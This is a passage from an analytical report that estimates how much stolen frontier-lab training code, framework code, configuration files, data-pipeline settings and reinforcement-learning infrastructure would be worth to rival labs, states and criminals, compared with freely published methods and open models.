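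Other comparisons use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones. The last column of the table converts each lag into a compute multiplier. The conversion assumes that efficiency triples every year and that better algorithms explain the whole gap.

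| Comparison | Lag of downloadable models | Equivalent multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best model overall | 93 days | 1.3 |
| Raschka, best American model | 177 days | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 1.4 |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months | 1.5 |
| Barry, computer security | 6–7 months | 1.7–1.9 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months | 1.4–1.7 |
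| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 2.1–2.5 |

These multipliers are well below the factors of 10 to 100 that Aschenbrenner expected secrets to be worth to China, but they are only a rough guide to the value of code. The gap between models could overstate the gap in methods, because some developers of downloadable models have fewer chips. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the gap in methods could be larger than it appears.

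Developers can release a model for download without publishing how they trained it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A thief who only wants a capable model can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so stolen training code is worth something to that thief only if it leads to a better model. A thief who wants to train its own models has to compare the stolen code with what developers have published about training, which may be further behind the frontier than Kimi is.

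### Hiring, papers and distillation

A thief should also compare the theft with other ways of getting the same benefit, such as hiring people who know the recipe. In the example, five such people at $5 million each would cost $25 million, less than the $35 million the stolen recipe was worth, and they would also know how to make it work. Criminals can't compete for staff like this, and a state-backed developer may find few of the right people willing to move. A rival lab can recruit openly, so hiring will often be the better choice for it.

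Reading what others publish costs even less. A public paper describes SDPO, and the GPT-2 speedrun produced an optimizer called Muon that developers later found useful for much larger models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count conference talks and casual conversations among the main ways secrets get out. The disadvantage is the wait. In the worked example, a thief who would read about the technique in two months anyway gains only a two-month advantage by stealing it.

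Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It usually breaks the stronger model's terms of service, but it requires no access to the lab's internal systems. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said some companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning partly because doing so makes distillation much harder. Distillation can pass on skills that took a lab a great deal of reinforcement learning to produce, so it substitutes most directly for stolen post-training recipes. It does little to reduce the cost of pretraining the next model.

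Failed experiments are hard to learn about in any of these ways. Papers rarely describe them, a model's answers do not reveal them, and a new employee will remember only some of the details.

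## Pretraining frameworks

A large model does not fit on one chip. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weight itself, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and the optimizer's running averages. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters and so needs about 11 terabytes, while an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. The pretraining framework has to spread such a model over about 140 chips before it can train at all, and over many more to finish in weeks. It can do this in four ways, and large runs combine them:

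- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and different text to work on. The groups average their adjustments after every step.
- Tensor parallelism splits a single large multiplication between chips. They exchange results constantly, so engineers try to keep them on the same fast connection, often inside one server.
- Pipeline parallelism puts the first layers of the model on one group of chips, the next layers on another, and so on. Some groups sit idle at the start and end of each batch.
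- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, the experts. Different chips hold different experts, so the tokens have to travel.

All four require communication. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, which leaves little computation to overlap with that communication. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Nvidia, 2026) reports that moving tokens between experts, if not optimized, can take up to 60% of such a model's training time.

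Frameworks also save memory by sharding the optimizer state, so that each chip stores only part of the optimizer's running averages. They do most multiplications with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and keep a higher-precision master copy of the weights. The framework periodically saves the state of the whole run as a checkpoint, which it reloads when a chip fails.

### Utilization

Engineers judge a framework largely by its model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into training the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

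MFU = (tokens per second × calculations per token) / peak calculations per second

Training a model takes about six calculations per token for each parameter, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 1,960 tokens per second on each H100. That is 376 trillion calculations a second, or 38% of the chip's peak of about 989 trillion. Including the calculations for attention, the step that compares tokens with one another, raises the figure to the 41% they report.

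Chip time is inversely proportional to utilization, so a framework that raises utilization from 35% to 45% cuts a run's chip time by 1 − 35/45, or about 22%. On the $200 million run in the earlier example, this would save $44 million, more than the $7.5 million it cost to rewrite the engine code. Stolen engine code can therefore be worth more than the wages of rewriting it, but only if the thief's own version would run slower.

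Unlike gains from better recipes, gains from higher utilization are capped. A developer already at 40% utilization could gain at most a factor of 2.5 from perfect code, and published runs fall far short of 100%.

### Open frameworks in 2026

Nvidia's Megatron-Core, the Allen Institute's Olmo-core, Google's MaxText and TorchTitan, from the developers of PyTorch, are all free to download. Google wrote MaxText for both its own TPU chips and Nvidia's chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Olmo-core rebuilt for mixture-of-experts models. The table compares its results with those of Megatron-Core, Olmo 3, Beam and the model described in *EngGPT2* (2026).

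| Run or benchmark | Chips | Model | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, on Olmo-core | 1,024 H100 | 32 billion parameters, all active | 41% |
| Olmo-core benchmark | 16 B300 | 12.9 billion, 1.6 billion active | 40% |
| Olmo-core benchmark | 512 B300 | 1.2 trillion, 58 billion active | 38% |
| Olmo-core, nine-step test | 512 B300 | 2.38 trillion, 58 billion active | 31% |
| Megatron-Core benchmark | 1,024 H100 | DeepSeek-V3 | about 37% |
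| EngGPT2 | up to 512 | Mixture of experts | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Beam | 6,144 B300 | 23 billion active | 21% steady, 18% with restarts |

The benchmarks somewhat overstate performance in real training. Tao and colleagues used the best rate they observed and sent tokens to experts at random, which keeps the load even. A real router slowed the smallest model by about 1% and the next smallest by about 9%. Nvidia also forced an even load, and it got its 37% by comparing a run that used 8-bit arithmetic with the chip's 16-bit peak.

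A thief would have to find something considerably better than Olmo-core, which is free and runs a trillion-parameter model at close to 40% utilization. Olmo-core originally slowed down as the team added experts, because it gathered and released the weights again for every small batch. The redesign took surprisingly few people. Tao led it as primary developer, with ten co-authors and AI tools that helped write the code.

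The figures for Beam are harder to interpret. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a utilization little more than half that of Tao and colleagues, measured against the same peak on the same type of chip. At 38% utilization, Beam would have needed 45% less chip time, a compute multiplier of 1.8. Few of the individual techniques in the previous section had a multiplier that large. Some of the gap may be due to scale, since Beam ran on twelve times as many chips as the largest Olmo-core benchmark. Beam was also a different model, and its figure comes from a real four-week run. The published figures don't separate the effects of these differences.

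Nvidia reports that developers have used Megatron-Core on thousands of chips, but the company's own mixture-of-experts benchmarks stop at 1,024. It is therefore uncertain how well the open frameworks work on very large clusters.

There is also little public evidence for some chips that outsiders rarely use. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports stable training of a DeepSeek model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei's open software, but only on 128 chips and for 800 steps of fine-tuning. DeepSeek has a program that moves tokens between experts. It tested the program on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but the version it released is for Nvidia chips. A Chinese developer short of Nvidia chips might value good Ascend code more than any other engine code, but an American lab is unlikely to have it.

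### OPT-175B and the limits of a published recipe

Meta's OPT-175B is an early example of a difficult training run by a team with good public methods. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team took most of its settings from OpenAI's published description of GPT-3. The training code combined Meta's open-source sharding software with the tensor parallelism in Nvidia's Megatron, as Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains. The code was fast, reaching about 47% of the peak throughput of 992 A100 chips.

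Hardware failures still forced the team to restart the run manually at least 35 times in two months and to replace more than 100 machines. *OPT-175B*, a set of notes on the run, estimates that it was training only 52% to 59% of the time. The loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, also diverged repeatedly. In response, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate by hand. They also tightened the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3 and tried SGD, a simpler optimizer with which progress soon stalled.

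The restarts were mostly an engine code problem and the divergences mostly a recipe problem, though a newer version of Megatron improved both speed and stability. Meta's model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten language tasks and did worse on three. GPT-3's published settings described a successful run but didn't explain what to do when a run began to fail. OpenAI's experiment records might have helped with that. Meta released its logbook, so later teams could read about these failures for free.

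### Olmo 3 and Marin

The contributions of the engine code and the recipe are easier to separate for Olmo 3. Its utilization came from the engine code, including custom programs for attention and code that writes checkpoints without stopping the run. The learning-rate schedule and the choice of data for each stage are part of the recipe, which Ettinger and colleagues also published.

Marin is an open project from Stanford that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Google's TPUs with its own free framework, Levanter. Training began on spare chips that Google could take back at any time. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that recovery from these interruptions was nearly automatic, so the engine code handled them well.

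The training recipe caused more trouble. Marin reports in its retrospective that it scaled up settings that had worked for an 8-billion-parameter model. The loss spiked much more often than before, and by step 80,000 the team could no longer control it. Limiting the gradients, skipping bad steps, rebuilding the optimizer's state and switching optimizers did not fix the problem. The team then added QK-Norm, which rescales two of the quantities used in attention. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

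QK-Norm is a good example of the small, decisive changes a thief would want, but other groups had already recommended it publicly. The Marin team knew about it and had left it out because their smaller model and a trial run with 70 billion parameters had been stable without it.

A later fault was in the engine's shuffling code. Levanter shuffled its training data by stepping through it at a fixed interval, which could fill a batch with related documents. Near step 190,000 the training loss shifted abruptly, although the intended data mix had not changed. The team also found test questions in Marin's mathematics data. They fixed both problems, went back to step 160,000 and repeated the final stage, discarding over a trillion tokens of training, equivalent to about a sixth of the finished model's total. The average test score rose from 63.0 to 65.2, but the data and the shuffle changed together,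 so it is unclear how much each contributed. The faulty shuffle was a single line of arithmetic, which suggests that engine code can also contain small but valuable details.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot disclosed

Chinese developers have published recipes for much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the layer sizes, batch sizes, learning rates and optimizer settings for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. It also describes loss spikes that kept returning after DeepSeek rolled back the run. The spikes came with extreme values in the experts, which the router seemed to make worse.

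DeepSeek found two fixes. One caps certain values inside the experts at 10, and anyone who reads the report can copy it. The other, Anticipatory Routing, chooses experts with a slightly older version of the weights. It slows training by about 20%, so the framework turns it on only after a spike and switches it off again later. The idea is part of the recipe, but the overall slowdown is negligible only because of the engine code. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either fix works.

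The optimizer Muon required a similar combination. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once, but ordinary sharding cuts matrices into pieces. DeepSeek wrote code that assigns complete matrices to chips, which usually uses less than 10% extra memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies Muon separately to each attention head and reports that this works better.

Moonshot's 2025 variant of Muon, MuonClip, addresses another weakness. In very large models trained with Muon, the products that attention computes can grow without limit, so MuonClip shrinks the weights responsible. By March 2026 Nvidia had built both Muon and MuonClip into Megatron-Core, so a thief who had stolen either one in 2025 would soon have had a free version that was already integrated into a training framework.

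Published fixes do not work in every setting. In some tests in *Musec* (2026), MuonClip failed to converge on small models at high learning rates. This is weak evidence against MuonClip at large scale, because those models are far smaller than Kimi and the paper proposes a competing method. Still, it suggests that a thief would have to tune a stolen fix.

### Are the configuration files worth more?

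QK-Norm and DeepSeek's cap support the common view that a framework adds little to what is public, while its configuration files add a lot. Both are short, and both helped rescue expensive runs. But many settings matter much less. A standard rule multiplies the learning rate by the square root of two, or 2^0.5, when the batch size doubles. Tao and colleagues found that an exponent of 0.53 gave smoother training, but this changes the learning rate by only about 2% per doubling. They also tested a lower learning rate for the experts, and the loss was 2.878 with it and 2.873 without it.

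A configuration file also doesn't show why its values were chosen. Megatron-Core's public examples multiply the experts' output by 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3, by 2.827 for Kimi K2 and by 2.5 or 5.0 for Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 models. Tao and colleagues point out that these numbers come with no controlled comparison. Without one, someone who stole a different value from a lab would not know whether it mattered.

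Other settings suit only the cluster they were tuned for. To train DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia used eight pipeline stages and two-way tensor parallelism on H100s, but four stages and no tensor parallelism on GB200s, which have more memory and faster connections. Nvidia found these layouts by trial and error, and a thief with different hardware would have to repeat much of that work.

Scaling laws, which predict the results of a large run from small ones, should transfer better. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a forecast that the project registered before training a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 1/300 of the run's computation. At that ratio, a developer could forecast a $200 million run for about $700,000, so a stolen scaling law alone would save little. But Marin's largest run was only about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V4's,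 and a scaling law that a lab had checked at the larger scale would be worth more.

Finding a good recipe costs far more than fitting a curve to it. Meta noted in 2022 that research and experiments can sometimes take ten times as many resources as the final training run. If a developer had to spend only as much on experiments as on a $200 million run, records that spared it a quarter of those experiments would be worth $50 million. Most published reports "only show what worked", as Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) puts it. Among the exceptions, Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists trials with their conclusions, and Tao and colleagues describe six abandoned attempts to speed up Olmo-core. But these come from teams with far fewer chips than a frontier lab.

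For most thieves, the configuration files probably add more value than the framework but less than the records of how the lab chose the settings.

### Reliability at extreme scale

The objection is that keeping tens of thousands of chips working together is a rare skill, and that much of it is in unpublished engine code. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* quotes Meta's explanation that the chips work in lockstep, so one failure may force the entire job to restart.

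At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. If each stop lasted ten minutes, the smaller run would lose about 5% of its time and the larger one about a third. Code that cut each stop to two minutes would be worth little to the developer of the smaller run and a great deal to the developer of the larger one. Beam had a milder version of this problem on 6,144 chips. Slow running after restarts reduced its average utilization from 21% to 18%, which added nearly four days to the run.

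Some engine code is also hard to reproduce from a description. DeepSeek reports that its program for running communication and calculation at the same time makes inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. Tao and colleagues tried related ideas for training. In one test, the overlap slowed the calculations by about a quarter. They also tried to combine everything in a single program, but this grew into a much larger project and they dropped it. A thief with DeepSeek's working training code might have avoided these problems.

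However, only three of Llama 3's training interruptions needed significant manual work, on a cluster 16 times the size of the one the OPT team had struggled with. Meta made that progress in about two years. Marin's recovery was nearly automatic with free software, though on a smaller system. Other large developers could presumably do the same without stealing code.

Reliability code is also hard to move. *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, a commentary on Meta's practice, describes checks that examine each machine every five minutes and report to the program that schedules jobs. Meta can do this more easily because its researchers and data centres belong to one company. A thief who rents chips, or uses a different kind, would have to rewrite many of these checks.

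A developer with a thousand chips would gain little from a stolen framework, since free frameworks already run well at that size. The code could be worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps more than the configuration files are worth, to a developer moving to a cluster of 50,000 or 100,000 similar chips for the first time. Few organisations are in that position, and they can usually afford to hire people who have done it before.

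## Data pipelines

The data pipeline produces the text that a pretraining framework trains a model on. A thief who got into this part of a lab could find four separate assets. The pipeline code extracts, filters, deduplicates, mixes and rewrites text. The pipeline settings are the thresholds, trained classifiers, mixture weights and prompts that the code uses. The processed dataset is the pipeline's output, ready for training. The licensed raw data is input that the lab has paid to use, such as books or news archives.

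Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count curation methods as insights but not raw datasets, which leaves processed datasets hard to classify. Their examples of insights include The Pile, a public collection of curated text. A processed dataset would give a thief the results of a lab's curation without the method. It is also large. Ettinger and colleagues report that the cleaned web text for Olmo 3 took up 36.5 terabytes, about 18 times the size Dean gives for a frontier model's weights. By contrast, a pipeline's settings, excluding the trained classifiers, might fit on a few pages.

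### From web page to training text

Extraction strips the menus and markup from a web page. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared two extraction programs with the ready-made text supplied by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens from each, and scored it on 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The models trained on text from the two programs scored 24.1 and 24.5, and the model trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7. The extraction method therefore affects how well a model performs, but a thief doesn't need to steal either program because both are free to download.

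Filtering then removes pages that are in the wrong language or of poor quality. Some filters are simple rules. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, computed more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse set of pages, chose 16 possible thresholds and tested them by training models. They kept three, one of which discards a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. An engineer could write that rule in a minute, but without such tests would not know which of the 16 helped.

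Other filters are trained classifiers, and their settings have a much larger effect. Li and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that learns from examples to tell good pages from ordinary ones, and changed only the examples of good writing. When the examples came from Wikipedia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered pages scored 35.7. When they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things simply, the score was 41.0. Keeping the best 20% of pages instead of the best 10% lowered it to 38.7. More elaborate methods, such as asking a language model whether each page was useful, did worse than fastText in smaller trials.

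The settings for deduplication can be just as unintuitive. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. This barely helped, and in one old snapshot the text they kept was worse than the text they removed. They got better results by deduplicating each snapshot separately. Ettinger and colleagues nevertheless deduplicated their whole web collection, cutting it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and then repeated the best pages up to seven times. A thief who copied the deduplication but not the repetition might well end up with a worse dataset.

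Next, the lab decides how much data to take from each source. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Olmo 3. A mixture is a list of shares, one for each source or topic, that add up to 1. The lab trains many tiny models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts test performance from the shares, and solves for the mixture with the best predicted performance. It also limits how often any source can repeat.

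Mixture weights are cheap to find. Chen and colleagues use about three 30-million-parameter models per source. If each trains on 3 billion tokens, the number used for Olmo 3, a search over 64 sources takes less than half the computation of training one of Li and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter models, which took 240 hours on one H100 chip. Even if the smaller models use the chips a tenth as efficiently, the search would cost about $2,000. *FastMix* (2026) reports a method that cuts the search from hundreds of chip-hours to nearly one.

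Mixture weights also fit only the collection the lab computed them for. Chen and colleagues had to recompute theirs whenever the Olmo team added or revised a source. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that the best mixture depends on model size too, with larger models doing best on more factual text and less mathematics and code. A thief might learn from a lab's weights what the lab considers important, but a thief with different data would still have to run its own search.

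Many pipelines now rewrite part of their text with a language model. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used a 12-billion-parameter model to turn low-quality pages into Wikipedia-style prose and high-quality pages into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. The program sends a page and a prompt to a model and saves the answer. The recipe is the prompts, the choice of model and pages, and the rules for discarding bad output. Su and colleagues published their prompts, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) provides more prompt templates from a controlled comparison, along with a 486-billion-token dataset made with the best configuration.

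Finally, developers have to choose the order in which the model sees the text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of broad material, then on 100 billion tokens that were about a fifth mathematics and a fifth code. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changed the mixture during training and beat a fixed one across 13 tests, with a 1-billion-parameter model and 25 billion tokens. But plausible orders can also fail. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that starting with synthetic data before any natural text was almost always a worse use of computation than training on more natural text.

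### The code without the data

Stolen pipeline code without its settings would add very little to what a thief can get for free. Nvidia, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI give away programs that process trillions of tokens. A lab's own version may run faster, but this would save little money because filtering is a small part of the cost of building a model. Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 H100 hours to rate 15 trillion tokens for educational value, which would cost $12,000 at $2 an hour.

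The code is much more useful with the settings, because the raw web text is public. Li and colleagues released a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. A thief could run a lab's classifiers and thresholds over it and get something close to the lab's own web data, though not an exact match, since OpenAI and Anthropic also crawl the web themselves. English web pages made up only 35% of Beam's training text. The code would not help a thief reproduce books, private archives or examples written by paid experts, which the thief would have to steal or buy separately.

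A thief with the prompts and the public crawl could remake a lab's rewritten web text, but would need chips to do so. At two calculations per parameter for each token, generating the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in Nemotron-CC took about 4.5 × 10^22 calculations, close to what it takes to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), making the synthetic data took 27% of the total computation for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The share should keep falling for larger models, because pretraining them takes more computation while rewriting a page with the same generator takes the same amount. A stolen dataset would therefore save a frontier developer some computation, but mainly the work of getting the method right.

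### How much curation alone improves a model

The most informative experiments keep the model and the amount of training fixed and change only the data. One comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and describes its rewriting method in *BeyondWeb* (2025). In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, and ARC tests school science.

| Source | Model and training text | Compared with | Result |
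|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, about 280 billion tokens | FineWeb-Edu, an earlier filtered dataset | MMLU rose from 37.3 to 50.8 |
| Penedo and colleagues | 1.7 billion, 350 billion tokens | FineWeb without the educational filter | MMLU rose from 33 to 37, ARC from 46 to 57 |
| Su and colleagues | 8 billion, 1 trillion tokens | Li and colleagues' dataset | MMLU rose from 53.4 to 59.0, the average of ten tests from 57.0 to 60.1 |
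| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion, 180 billion tokens | Synthetic text from Nemotron-CC | Average of 14 tests rose from 61.1 to 63.7 |
| Ettinger and colleagues | 1 billion, 100 billion tokens | Web topics in their natural proportions | Prediction error on test answers fell by 0.056 bits per byte, though 13 of 54 tasks got worse |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 billion, 100 billion tokens | All sources in their natural proportions | 12% better on average, and the same performance in a third of the steps |

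These differences are large for changes that don't alter the model itself, but MMLU probably exaggerates them. Small models score close to guessing until they have learned enough to start improving, so a small advantage in learning can produce a large difference in score. The new data also resembles the tests more closely. Some of Su and colleagues' rewritten pages are multiple-choice questions, and their gain across ten tests was only a little over half their gain on MMLU. Leaked test questions seem a less likely explanation, because when Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU and trained again, the score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

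*BeyondWeb* gives enough detail to convert its gain into a compute multiplier. The model trained on DatologyAI's text needed 66.2 billion tokens to match what the other model reached after 180 billion. For a model of fixed size, computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so

m = 180 / 66.2 ≈ 2.7

On a $200 million run, a multiplier of 2.7 would save $126 million, nearly twice as much as the stolen recipe in the earlier example. If public methods improved threefold every year, they would catch up in about 11 months.

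A thief should expect considerably less. In the tests against other synthetic datasets, 60% of the training text came from RedPajama, a minimally curated web collection, so a developer that already filters its web text well would gain less. The calculation also leaves out the cost of rewriting, and DatologyAI has an obvious interest in reporting a high number. Beam's quality classifier offers a more conservative comparison. Its 26% saving over Li and colleagues' free classifier corresponds to a multiplier of 1.35.

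### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

If better data explains most of the progress that people attribute to better algorithms, data pipelines could deserve more protection than training code. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the case for the first half of this. Its argument has four steps:

1. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as whatever improvement is left after accounting for compute, so the figure includes any gains from better data.
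2. Core training methods and architectures changed little between 2022 and 2024.
3. Models of the same size, trained with the same amount of compute, nevertheless became much better.
4. Over the same period, developers moved from mostly uncurated web pages to selected and synthetic text that closely matched the skills they were testing. Most of the remaining improvement therefore came from data.

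The claim that "algorithmic progress" includes better data is fairly uncontroversial. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as progress from better algorithms or data, and calls the term something of a misnomer. The evidence that much of this progress comes from better data is thinner. The essay's main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 with a practically identical architecture and training setup. But Qwen3 also had a larger dataset, so the comparison doesn't separate data quality from quantity. The essay acknowledges that it offers no detailed evidence, and suggests training old and new model recipes on old and new data to see which change matters more.

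*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes an experiment that combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Changing the data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and changing the model recipe gave 3.7.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to Transformers. This seems to conflict with the newer experiment, but both results could be right, because the move to Transformers began in 2017, before the newer experiment's starting point, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test data selection.

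The two multipliers cannot be multiplied together. Their product is 44, but the post reports that changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The gains overlap a great deal in terms of compute, although the post describes them as mostly independent, which is true of the test scores. A thief who already had an excellent model recipe would probably get less than a 12.0-fold gain from a stolen data recipe.

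People also disagree about whether better synthetic data counts as algorithmic progress. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, says it does because better algorithms produce it. The definition matters for the history of AI but matters little for theft, since the prompts used to generate the data are in the data pipeline either way.

Scale is a more serious problem. The largest runs in the experiment used 10^19 calculations, and Beam used over 300,000 times as many. The post suggests that small models need carefully selected text because they can absorb so little, while large ones may benefit from almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and Su and colleagues cite evidence that repeating the same text brings diminishing returns after about four passes. Their best subset contained only 1.1 trillion tokens, so they used a broader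 selection for a 15-trillion-token run. That model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU but by only 0.5 on average across all the tests. The comparison isn't controlled, because Meta trained the Llama model.

Some evidence suggests, however, that the advantage of better data does not shrink as models grow. *BeyondWeb* reports gains of 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 points over Nemotron-CC's synthetic text at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with no clear decline over that range. Li and colleagues found that ten curation methods ranked in nearly the same order on models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. But a method can keep its rank while its lead shrinks, and all of these models are much smaller than frontier models.

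It seems to be only a minor problem for a thief if a lab tuned its pipeline settings to one family of models. Li and colleagues found that improvements in data were largely independent of the training settings, although they mostly used a single tokenizer. Pipeline settings seem to depend more on the rest of the pipeline. Adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources raised the score of a weak web dataset by 2.2 points but lowered the score of Li and colleagues' own well-filtered dataset by 1.2. A thief would therefore do better to take a whole set of settings than to pick out the best-looking one.

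The argument is hard to apply to theft, mainly because every dataset in the experiment was public, so anyone can get the full gain of 12.0 without stealing anything. The argument shows that data curation matters, but stolen curation is worth only what a lab knows beyond the open datasets. Labs also bought some of their data progress from companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply expert-written examples and reinforcement-learning tasks. The essay puts each company's 2025 revenue at about $1 billion. A thief would find that material in the datasets or at the contractors, but not in the pipeline code.

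### What each thief would take, and how long it would last

The most useful files to a rival lab are probably the quality classifiers with their labelled examples, the rewriting prompts, and the records of the tests behind both. The lab could use them within weeks because it already has raw data and engineers. The test records would not save it much chip time. Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 H100 hours to train more than 70 models while designing the FineWeb dataset. At $2 an hour, that is $160,000, which is trivial next to the cost of a frontier run. Records from large runs would be worth far more, because they would show which filters still helped after trillions of tokens.

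A state-backed developer short of chips would benefit most from the processed dataset, which provides the lab's whole data multiplier without any reconstruction and includes licensed text that the developer may be unable to buy. Its size makes it hard to steal. Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens would fill about 60 terabytes at the same ratio of bytes to tokens as Olmo 3's web text. If that is too much to take, the classifiers and prompts are the next most useful target, although filters built for English may work less well in other languages.

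Criminals would find it hard to sell a filter threshold. The dataset and the licensed raw data are more useful for extortion, even to criminals who could never train a model on them, because publishing them could expose personal information or cause trouble with the owners of the text.

Mixture weights would go out of date first, as soon as the lab changed its sources. Prompts for rewriting text might stay useful for several months to a year, given how quickly researchers are publishing controlled comparisons. A good classifier seems to last longer. Li and colleagues released theirs in 2024, and Reflection still used it as a baseline in 2026, when its own classifier was better by a factor of only 1.35. The processed dataset may last about as long, because the public web text in it changes slowly and *BeyondWeb* found little benefit from rewriting with models larger than 3 billion parameters.

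AI agents could shorten all of these periods, because much of data curation is proposing a filter, training a small model and checking its score.

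## Reinforcement-learning infrastructure

A pretraining run uses a fixed collection of text, but reinforcement learning generates training data as it runs, so the code has to run the model, the tasks and the trainer at the same time and keep them synchronized. Aschenbrenner expected reinforcement learning to be one of the areas where secret methods would matter most, and in early 2025 labs had published very little about how they did it.

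### One training step

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an unusually well-documented run, in which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained a model with 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Each step of the run had four parts:

1. The generators, which are chips running a copy of the model, attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each. An average attempt took between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, since a software task can involve many rounds of reading files, editing them and running commands.
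2. Graders scored the attempts. Automated tests can check a bug fix, while another model may have to judge the design of a website.
3. The trainer compared the 16 attempts at each task and adjusted the weights to make the better ones more likely.
4. The trainer sent the new weights back to the generators.

For the comparison, most open projects use a version of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method from DeepSeek. It gives attempt *i*, with score *R_i*, an advantage of

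A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage. Generation and training each took about 44% of it, and grading took the other 13%. The model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

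Attempts take very different amounts of time. The average duration varied 66-fold across the 25 task sources that Xiaomi profiled. Thousands of chips would sit idle if the trainer waited for the slowest attempts, so most large systems are asynchronous, meaning that the generators keep producing attempts while the trainer updates the weights. As a result, some attempts come from an older version of the model than the one the trainer is updating.

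### Why runs collapse

The trainer corrects for this lag with an importance ratio, which it computes for every token:

r = probability under the trainer's model / probability under the generator's model

A token that has become twice as likely since the generator produced it has a ratio of 2. Extreme ratios make updates erratic, so trainers cap them or ignore the tokens that have them.

The ratio can differ from 1 even when the generator and trainer hold identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that generators usually run on a fast serving program such as vLLM or SGLang, while trainers run on a separate engine such as Megatron. The two add numbers in different orders and round them differently. A discrepancy of 0.01% per token, if always in the same direction, would put the probability of a 10,000-token answer off by a factor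 of 2.7. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert.

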